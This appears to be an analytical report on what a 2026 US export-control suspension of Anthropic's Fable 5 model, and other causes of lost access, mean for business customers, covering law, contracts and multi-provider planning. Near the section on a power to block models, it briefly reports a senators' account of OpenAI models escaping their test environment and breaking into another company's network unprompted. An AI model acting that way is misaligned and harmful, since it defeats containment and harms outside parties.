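The new classifier could cause a fall like that without any change in the model, because it raises false alarms on work like debugging. If blocked tasks scored zero and Fable 5 did as well as before on the rest, blocking about 70% of the tasks would lower the score from 86.2 to 25.9. If the benchmark instead counted Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked requests, the classifier would be a weaker explanation for such a large fall, since Opus 4.8 should solve a good share of the tasks.

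Two overall scores can't show whether the model got worse or the classifier was overcautious. To show that the model had deteriorated, a tester would have to run the same tasks under the same settings, repeat them to allow for chance, and count only the answers that came from Fable 5. The only technical change Anthropic described was to the safeguards, so the classifier is the more likely cause. If the model had got worse, customers would have reason to stop using it altogether, but an overcautious classifier is mainly a reason to send debugging work elsewhere and keep Fable 5 for other tasks.

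### Losing a model and losing a vendor

Customers had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5. A large company would normally test a new model on its own tasks, and have its security and legal staff review the terms, before using it for anything important. Fable 5's terms needed extra review because Anthropic required customer data to be retained for 30 days with this model so that it could study jailbreaks. Anthropic said this policy carried "real costs" with customers. Legion's complaint is the main evidence that anyone had built a product around Fable 5 by 12 June, and few other production systems are likely to have depended on it by then.

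Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which is roughly how many could have opened the model. Most of them had probably done no more than try it, so each may have lost little.

Anthropic's other models kept running, which further limited the damage. A customer who loses one model keeps the account, the contract, the billing arrangements and the code that connects to the provider. Its developers change the model name in their code, check the results and put up with somewhat weaker answers. If the whole provider becomes unavailable, requests to all its models fail, and so do its own applications, such as the coding tool the developers might have used to make repairs. The customer then needs an account with another company, approval to send its data there, new connecting code and a model that does the job. Switching might take an hour if the business has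 prepared for this, but could take weeks if it hasn't, depending on how strict its approvals are.

The June suspension therefore tested how much customers depended on a single model. It hardly tested their dependence on a single vendor, although Dunham took it as a warning about that in her report of Pelosi's talk. A company that used only Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing on 12 June, but a company with contracts at three providers would still have had failed requests if one of its programs called Fable 5 and had no failover.

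Defenders of Dunham's reading can reply that customers had a fallback only because Lutnick named just two models in the Commerce order. If he had named every Claude model, Anthropic would have had the same few hours to work out which of its users were foreign, and would still have been unable to do it. It would presumably have had to turn off every model, including Opus 4.8. Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, raised a similar concern when he asked who could stop the government from doing the same to "another company, like OpenAI".

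This reply is right that the way the order took effect didn't depend on Fable 5 being new or unusually capable, so it isn't reassuring that most customers coped easily. But the reply relies on an event that didn't happen, and the losses of June can't be used to estimate how much damage it would have done. Most customers were only inconvenienced by losing the newest of several models for three weeks. If they had lost all of Anthropic's models for that long, work would have stopped at businesses that had spent years building on them. How seriously to take that prospect depends on how likely such an order is.

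## Could the same thing happen to another provider?

Yes, it could happen at least to an American provider whose model officials consider dangerous. The Commerce Department has not given up the powers it claimed in June, and no court has ruled on them because Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit when access returned. Several lawyers doubt that the powers exist, but their doubts would not have helped customers much at the time. A provider that gets such a letter will probably obey it before challenging it, because disobeying risks criminal and civil penalties.

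### The law behind the letter

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the military-intelligence section, allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the users it targets.

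Both grounds apply only to things the export laws cover, and only when someone exports or transfers them. It isn't clear that either condition held in June. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding these laws to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

One doubt is whether a model is something Commerce can control. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The design drawings for a chip clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether Fable 5 does. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered the weights of some models. Mayer Brown says the June letter was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that the letter doesn't identify any item the models are needed to develop, produce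 or use.

The bigger doubt is whether using a model remotely is an export, since the user gets answers but not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, and companies across the industry have relied on them. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau the power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

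The opinions are better evidence than the bill, which hasn't passed and shows only that its sponsors thought the power was missing or unclear. In the opinions, the bureau interpreted its own rules three times over five years. It can change that interpretation, but a company that checked the bureau's website on 11 June would have had no reason to think that letting a foreigner use a chatbot was an export.

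Commerce could reply that the opinions are about ordinary software. A model that writes working attack code may give its user something much closer to controlled technical information than an online spreadsheet does. Mayer Brown allows that the letter could be read narrowly along these lines, as targeting the models' offensive output and not claiming authority over AI models in general. The firm also accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services, though that doesn't explain a worldwide restriction.

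Two Democrats and two Republicans also questioned the procedure in the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the steps that section 4817 requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology, including consultation with other agencies and public notice. The emerging-technology section could cover users everywhere, but if they read the statute correctly, it requires a process that Commerce seems to have skipped. The military-intelligence section allows a private letter, but it applies to a limited set of users.

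A court might have found the order unlawful for any of these reasons, but Commerce or the White House might have tried again under another law. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, writing for Tech Policy Press, mentions arms export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over foreign transactions in an emergency.

### What Kessler told Congress

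Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked for $301 million for export enforcement, up from $122 million. He didn't mention Anthropic in the statement, but committee members brought it up.

In the exchanges reporters published, Kessler talked more about the danger of the models than the wording of the statutes. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards that the whole government would use to review frontier models (the most advanced ones). He expected more rules on the release of these models, and said the framework for now was an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June.

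That order asks developers to voluntarily submit models for testing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered, according to S&P Global, that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. This seems to be the plainest statement by any official that another provider could get a letter like Anthropic's.

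Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

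The bureau may have good reasons to avoid a fixed rule, which can miss a danger nobody foresaw. But customers can't plan around a power whose limits depend on what officials think of each new model.

### What the end of the controls left open

When Commerce eased the restrictions, it still interpreted the law as treating access to a model as an export. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Axios quotes, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 transfers to the listed organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". He would have had little reason to include those words if access no longer counted as an export.

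Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), another law firm's note, suggests that companies in the same position consider doing the same, because talks may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. This is sensible advice for a provider that wants its product back on sale, but if every provider follows it, no court will decide whether Commerce has this power.

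Kate Koren, who analysed the episode with two colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says customers must assume it can happen again with any model. Four days after the order, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). He predicted that people would expect the government to see future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too. He added that the risk he meant was a government cut-off, not the models themselves.

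"Any model" is probably too broad a forecast, but it is a reasonable rule for planning. The June order covered only Anthropic's two strongest models. Mayer Brown thinks the reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI through the cloud, especially tools that find weaknesses in software. The newest and strongest models therefore seem most at risk, and a small model that sorts invoices much less so.

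Anthropic may also have been a special target. It was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Just Security notes that some people suspected a connection. If they were right, customers of a company on better terms with the administration would have less to worry about. But Just Security also says that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, one-off private directives may be the only tool Commerce has, which is a reason to expect more such orders whatever the motive in June.

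HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, a provider could obey an order like June's while still serving many of its American users. That would help Americans but leave everyone else worse off. It might also make such an order more likely, since officials would no longer face a shutdown that hurts American businesses.

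### OpenAI's delayed release

The government influenced an OpenAI release before Anthropic's suspension had ended. On 26 June, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had shown the models to the government in advance and was limiting the release at the government's request. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, quotes its explanation that this "short-term step" was the best path to a wider release "in the coming weeks". Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the new model's users.

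Nobody has reported an export control order against OpenAI. The company complied with a government request two weeks after Anthropic received a letter threatening penalties. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, but it also had an obvious interest in avoiding the same treatment, so it is hard to say how free its choice was.

The delay disrupted customers much less than the suspension did. They could keep using the models they already had, so nothing they had built stopped working. A business that had planned a product around GPT-5.6 would have had to wait, but businesses often wait for late software. The wait would matter more if a competitor was among the chosen partners.

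The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that providers other than Anthropic were at risk. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats both cases as part of a broader turn towards "ad hoc government control" by an administration that had generally favoured deregulation.

### The rules as of December 2026

The government has done a good deal since June to set up testing and oversight of AI companies, but much less to tell customers when it might cut off a model.

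Executive Order 14409 of 2 June came ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It sets up a voluntary review in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. In principle, the review should help customers, because officials can raise objections before anyone depends on a model. But taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a later order. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its models and worked with it on the risks, and it still received the letter three days after the release.

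In early August, the White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) says in a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that the threshold for covering a model is classified. If so, customers can't look up whether a model they are about to buy is subject to the review.

Also in August, five Democratic US senators (2026) wrote to the administration about the effect on customers. They warned that companies and allies who can't predict whether they will keep access to American models "will plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by switching to Chinese ones. They reported that the share price of one Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the suspension began. The rise may have had other causes, so it is only weak evidence of what investors expected customers to do. The senators asked for the criteria for imposing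 and lifting restrictions, the legal authority behind them, and a way for companies to appeal.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026), but it creates no legally binding rules (*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Kanchwala, 2026). A constitution would also normally limit the government, but all the reported commitments are the companies'. Good audits might prevent some of the failures that alarm officials, but they don't assure customers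 about what officials will do when one happens.

A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses remote use by regulating chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't affect an ordinary business's access to American models, but it could affect a firm that has moved to a Chinese model as a precaution, if that model's developer needs those data centres to train the next version. The rule seems easier to defend legally than the June letter. The licence applies to the chips, which are physical goods, so Commerce doesn't have to show that using a computer remotely is an export.

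Congress has meanwhile moved towards giving the government a statutory power to block AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that House members introduced a "kill switch" bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says a Senate draft in September combined a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws.

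By early December there were three more developed proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their effects on customers would differ:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Customers might wait longer for new models, but those that arrived would already have official approval, so sudden withdrawals should become rarer.
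- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have more freedom, but customers would have less to go on when trying to guess which models the government might block.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. Customers could eventually judge a model's prospects against those standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

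The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. That gap would be awkward for customers.

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would probably make access most certain, because customers can't build on a model they have never had. It wouldn't remove the risk, because a problem can turn up after approval, as one did with Fable 5 after the government's tests. A new statute also wouldn't automatically cancel the old ones, so Commerce could still send another is-informed letter unless Congress also limited the use of export controls on AI models.

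### What Anthropic tells investors

In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes the June export restrictions and warns that similar actions could occur in the future. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company also lists President Trump's February instruction to federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic says such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers and others, whatever the outcome.

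Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes its warning that customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning concerns the dispute with the Pentagon, but customers who fear another export control order would have the same reasons to hesitate.

None of this is strong evidence of how likely another order is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned, and they have little reason to leave anything out. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and includes the possibility that AI destroys humanity. Still, it would be odd for a customer to assume that the June episode can't recur when the provider is telling its investors that it might.

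### The case for a power to block models

Some of the order's strongest critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. In its statement on the night of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard. The five senators also support quick action against genuine risks. One of them, Schiff, later introduced the MONITOR Act.

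The senators' letter illustrates their concern with an incident from July, when OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. A provider has commercial reasons to keep a profitable model running, and it may underestimate a danger if admitting it would be expensive. Customers bear only some of the harm from a bad decision, because a model can also hurt people who never bought anything from its maker. These are ordinary reasons to let a public authority order a dangerous product off the market, and they apply whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous.

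Export controls suit this purpose badly. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, argues that weak controls let adversaries get dangerous technology, while strict ones cut off the revenue American firms need to develop their next products and encourage buyers and foreign governments to find or build alternatives. He says this has happened before with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other things. He doesn't think technical fixes will settle the matter either, and admits he has no clearly better option.

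His dilemma is about who gets the technology. A model that breaks into other companies' systems without instructions is dangerous even when Americans use it, so an order directed at foreigners is an odd way to address that danger. A statute on unsafe models could regulate the model itself, regardless of the user's nationality.

The value of such a statute to customers would depend on its procedure. The senators asked about advance notice, a chance for the company to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. Deadlines would have given Fable 5's customers some idea in June whether to wait or rebuild. If officials had declared an emergency, most customers would still have lost the model that Friday night, because advance notice also gives attackers time to use a model before it is shut down.

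## In what other ways can an AI provider stop serving a customer?

Customers rarely lose access to an AI model because of an order like the one in June. They are far more likely to lose it because of a technical fault or because the provider has retired the model. The table gives six other causes, each with a case from 2026.

| Cause | Who decides | Case | Notice | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
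| Technical outage | Nobody | Errors across Claude models, 24 August | None | Some requests; other providers |
| Retirement of a model | The provider | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 15 June | 62 days | The provider's other models |
| Change in terms or behaviour | The provider | 30-day data retention for Fable 5, 9 June | Came with the launch | Older models |
| Refusal to serve some customers | The provider | OpenAI's Daybreak tiers, August | None; the others never had access | The provider's general models |
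| Government bar on buyers | A government | The Pentagon and Anthropic, from March | Months, in practice | Service to other customers |
| Model kept internal | The provider | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, November | None | Everything the customer already uses |

### Outages

On Monday 24 August, an unusually large share of requests to Claude models failed from 6:50 to 9:36 am Paris time, at the start of the working day there but late in the evening in California. Anthropic (2026) posted the first notice on its status page 16 minutes after the errors began.

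The outage affected models including Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could fall back on Opus 4.8, but on that August morning both might have failed at once. A short outage can be worse than the suspension in this respect, because it can affect all of a provider's models.

Anthropic reported that its API was up 99.46% of the time in the 90 days to 26 August, which means it was down for about 12 hours. For the 90 days to 10 June, which overlap with the later period by roughly two weeks, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17%, or about 18 hours of downtime. At those rates, the API would be down for 47 to 73 hours a year.

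OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026. That is about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, or less than an hour a year.

The two figures are far apart, but they cover different months, and OpenAI warns that its figure is an aggregate over all models, customer tiers and types of error. One customer's experience could be much worse. Pingoru tracks both companies' status pages, so its records can be compared over the same period. Adding up the monthly hours in its *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) and *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) shows that each company had at least one open incident for about 19% of the time between April and late October.

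The match doesn't prove that Anthropic and OpenAI are equally reliable, because an open incident may be trivial and Pingoru counts all of Anthropic's products but only OpenAI's API. The match is still a reason not to choose OpenAI based on the 99.99% figure.

The uptime figures also leave out the suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 of the 90 days to 26 August, yet Anthropic's uptime figure for the API corresponds to only about 12 hours of downtime. A buyer can use uptime to compare how often providers' systems break, but it is almost no help in judging the risk Pelosi described.

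### Retired models

A provider can also retire a model, which, unlike an outage, is usually permanent. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date.

Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June, three days into the suspension. It had announced the date on 14 April, giving businesses two months to prepare, and had told them which models to use instead. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a platform for linking apps into automated workflows, that any workflow still using either model would fail. Both models had been available for more than a year, so businesses had had far longer to build on them than on Fable 5. The suspension got far more attention, but the retirement could easily have caused more disruption for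 a business that had missed the emails about Opus 4.

Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that it retires old models because keeping them available costs money and adds complexity. It keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to offer those models to the public again at some point, but this is of little use to a customer whose software needs one now.

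OpenAI promises longer notice, with at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown.

OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which gives customers only three months' notice. Both seem to be generally available models, and OpenAI's page gives no reason for the shorter period. On OpenAI's developer forum (OpenAI, 2026), someone complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI may have had an unpublished reason, but customers shouldn't treat the six months' notice as a guarantee.

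A replacement may also be better in general but worse for a particular job. Another thread on the forum is a request for OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement", and a game developer there worries that losing an image model will break the look of a project. Customers who have fine-tuned a model can lose more, because the fine-tuned version shuts down along with the model it came from. OpenAI will stop taking new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform on 6 January, so a customer whose fine-tuned GPT-4o stops working eight days later won't be able to train a replacement there.

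Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model may still be available on one platform after it is gone from another. Anthropic tells customers on any cloud platform to check the dates themselves and not to rely on an email.

### Changed terms and changed behaviour

A provider can keep a model running and still make it unusable for some customers. For example, Fable 5 launched with 30-day data retention. A law firm that had promised its clients that no outside company would store their documents couldn't use the model without breaking or renegotiating that promise.

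Anthropic also limited some requests about AI development at launch, and at first users couldn't see the limits. A hidden limit is worse for the customer than an open refusal, because a developer who doesn't know about it may waste days looking for the fault in their own work instead of taking the task to another model.

Some API changes stop existing software from working. Many programs set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary between attempts. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Deleting the setting fixes the error, but a customer who used a low temperature to keep answers consistent has to find another way to do that.

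Customers can also end up on a different model without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig pointed out in June that some companies' software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost it on 12 June without anyone there deciding to use it. Specifying an exact version avoids this, but the company then has to replace that version when the provider retires it.

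ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, published an analysis of 872 provisions across eight AI platforms on 11 June, the day before the order. It concluded that "the terms your AI provider sets become the terms your product operates under".

### Customers a provider won't serve

Providers already limit their strongest cyber tools to customers they have vetted. The 7 August entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for "approved defenders" who find and fix security flaws. A security firm without approval can still buy OpenAI's general models, but it competes with firms that have stronger tools.

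In its retirement notices, OpenAI says an earlier cyber preview model is due to shut down on 1 February 2027 and recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you" as a replacement. Two customers who lose the same model may therefore get different substitutes.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict service by country, and OpenAI can suspend a customer who uses its services somewhere it doesn't support. Both bar customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Anthropic's standard terms would, for example, bar Cohere from training its Command models on Claude's answers.

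A provider can go further and withhold a model from all customers. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. As with the delay to GPT-5.6, nothing customers already use stops working. Customers would be harmed later and more slowly, if the provider used its best model to build products that compete with theirs. The Axios report gives no sign that either company plans this, but customers who rent a model would be in a much weaker position if it happened.

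### The Pentagon's ban

In June the Commerce Department restricted what Anthropic could supply. In March the Pentagon, a customer, had itself ended the relationship and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they disagreed over military use of Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

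*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 15 June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. So up to a third may still have been running on Claude three months after the break, even though the department is one of the best-funded customers in the world. The department released the figure during a public quarrel and would have had every reason to make the move sound quick. But it is one of the few published indications of how long it takes a very large organisation to leave an AI provider.

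The department added that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Three months later, Dunham wrote down the same conclusion about vendor dependence.

Courts have so far ruled differently on two parallel designations, which rest on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

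The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is close to Pelosi's worry about the off switch, with the Pentagon as the customer. The argument also applies to any other provider that runs a model for a customer, since the provider can influence that model.

### What the contracts promise

The standard contracts give customers very little protection against any of this. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* published in November 2026 allows the company to suspend some or all of a customer's service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing that service. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is gone, but it accepts no liability for anything the customer loses in the meantime.

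This clause covers most of what happened in June, but it applies less clearly to American customers with only American staff, because the order didn't forbid Anthropic to serve them. Anthropic could reply that it only needs a reasonable belief, and that it couldn't tell which customers those were. The clause also allows suspension when providing the service would become materially more expensive, as it surely would have if Anthropic had needed to check every user's immigration status.

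Anthropic may also suspend service if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It can end a contract immediately if the law prohibits the service, or without a reason on 30 days' notice. A customer could therefore lose access to every model with less warning than the minimum of 60 days it gets before losing one old model.

European customers sign with an Irish subsidiary, and Irish law governs their contracts. That didn't help them in June, because the American parent had to obey the order.

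Even if a customer could prove that Anthropic had broken the contract, it would recover little. The terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and they limit other damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Most disputes go to private arbitration after a 45-day attempt to settle. Given these terms, Legion LegalTech's decision to sue the government rather than Anthropic looks sensible.

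OpenAI's agreement of 1 January 2026 is similar on the main points. A copy archived by ConductAtlas shows that fees are generally non-refundable and that neither side can recover lost profits. ConductAtlas's summary lists a legal requirement as one of three grounds for suspending service. OpenAI's May 2025 version also excused failures caused by events outside the company's control, including "governmental action". Anthropic has a shorter clause to the same effect.

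Unlike Anthropic's terms, the 2025 version gave OpenAI no general right to drop a customer without a reason before the agreed period ended. It also let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and the 2026 agreement keeps that right. The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, and must then give 30 days' notice. But this right is little help to a customer who wants to keep the old service. Under the 2025 wording, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend might also have owed the unspent remainder if it left, depending on whether its departure counted as "for cause".

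Neither company's general agreement promises a level of uptime. In the cloud business, "service credits" usually means money off a later bill when the service has been down for longer than the contract allows, but in its *Service credit terms* (2026), OpenAI uses the phrase for balances that customers have paid for in advance or received as a promotion. Small businesses that click "I agree" get the standard terms. Large customers can often negotiate better ones, and OpenAI says it may sell some of them dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

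### What regulators require of banks and insurers

Ben Lipczynski of the services firm Origina argues in the TechRadar article *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that a contract alone can't guarantee uninterrupted access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms support this. He also writes that many organisations lost a business-critical capability in June, but he doesn't name any. He advises planning for the loss of any important supplier, and financial regulators already require something similar.

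The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers digital services they buy from outside, defined broadly enough to include access to an AI model. The strictest rules concern services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Screening payments for fraud would probably count, but a chatbot that answers questions about holiday entitlement would not.

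For those functions, article 28 requires a documented and tested exit plan. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house without disrupting its business. Article 29 covers concentration risk. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other important services. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several providers. DORA allows a bank to rely on one provider, but the bank must be able to show that it considered the risk.

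Article 30 of DORA also requires a contract for a critical or important function to include a transition period, in which the provider keeps the service going while the customer moves. Anthropic's standard terms have no such period, and access ends when the contract does. A European bank that wanted Claude for fraud screening would therefore have to negotiate its own agreement.

Canada's rules apply to many of the customers Pelosi sells to. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's banks and federally regulated insurers, and its guideline B-10 on third-party risk has been in force since May 2024. OSFI expects an institution to assess concentration before it signs a contract and regularly afterwards. This includes the institution's own reliance on one supplier or region and the danger that many institutions depend on the same supplier. For critical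 arrangements, OSFI expects contingency and exit plans that would work in a sudden failure as well as an orderly departure. B-10 sets out principles and leaves more of the detail to each institution than DORA does.

The hardest test of both sets of rules would come if a government cut off all of a provider's products. A transition period in a contract would not help once the law forbade the provider to serve the customer, so a bank could rely only on an alternative it had already set up.

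## Does using several providers remove the risk?

Using several providers removes much of the risk of losing any one of them, if the customer has set up and tested the switch in advance. It helps much less when something affects all of them, such as a government order covering every advanced American model.

### How companies buy AI now

Most large companies already use more than one provider. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, done for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that 81% of the companies had three or more families of models in testing or production. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and the sample wasn't random.

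Companies that sell AI software report similar results. Dataiku cites a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, 81% of whom expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026. Opinion was more divided in a survey in Box's *Change*, where 44% of respondents called using several models the best way to expand AI, 23% said they standardised on one, and 32% said it depended on the task.

A company with several providers may still be unable to replace one with another. In a survey by Zapier, which connects companies' apps, 47% of respondents said that if they lost an AI vendor, at least one key business function would stop working properly. Another 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. Zapier markets its product as a way to reduce this dependence, so it has an interest in high numbers.

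Usage records are better evidence than surveys, though they have gaps too. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses traffic from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. Over 70% of them use three or more models, but those models could all come from one provider. Okta, which handles employees' sign-ins at more than 20,000 organisations, found that most used more than one AI platform in June 2026. The share using only one fell by 1.2 percentage points from May. The suspension might partly explain the drop, but companies were adding AI tools anyway.

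Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of the American businesses in data from the business payments company Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the share paying both was 16% early in the year and 8% a year before that. Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 businesses, according to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*, and include any payment during the month.

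Kharazian suggests that many of these companies pay for two providers because their engineers prefer one model and their sales staff another. In that case neither provider backs up the other. If Anthropic goes down, the engineers stop working, and the sales team's ChatGPT subscription doesn't help them unless someone has already connected it to the engineers' tools.

### Cheaper models and fewer Claude users

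Businesses have also switched from Fable 5 to cheaper models, but mostly to others from Anthropic. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. Nusca (2026) notes in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* that Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, costs half as much and, by Anthropic's account, comes close to Fable 5.

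In its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Its share of spending then stalled. By late August, Opus 5 had overtaken it, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Customers had to fall back on Opus 4.8 in June, but even when they could choose Fable 5 again in July, they spent 3.5 times as much on Opus 4.8, according to a breakdown quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

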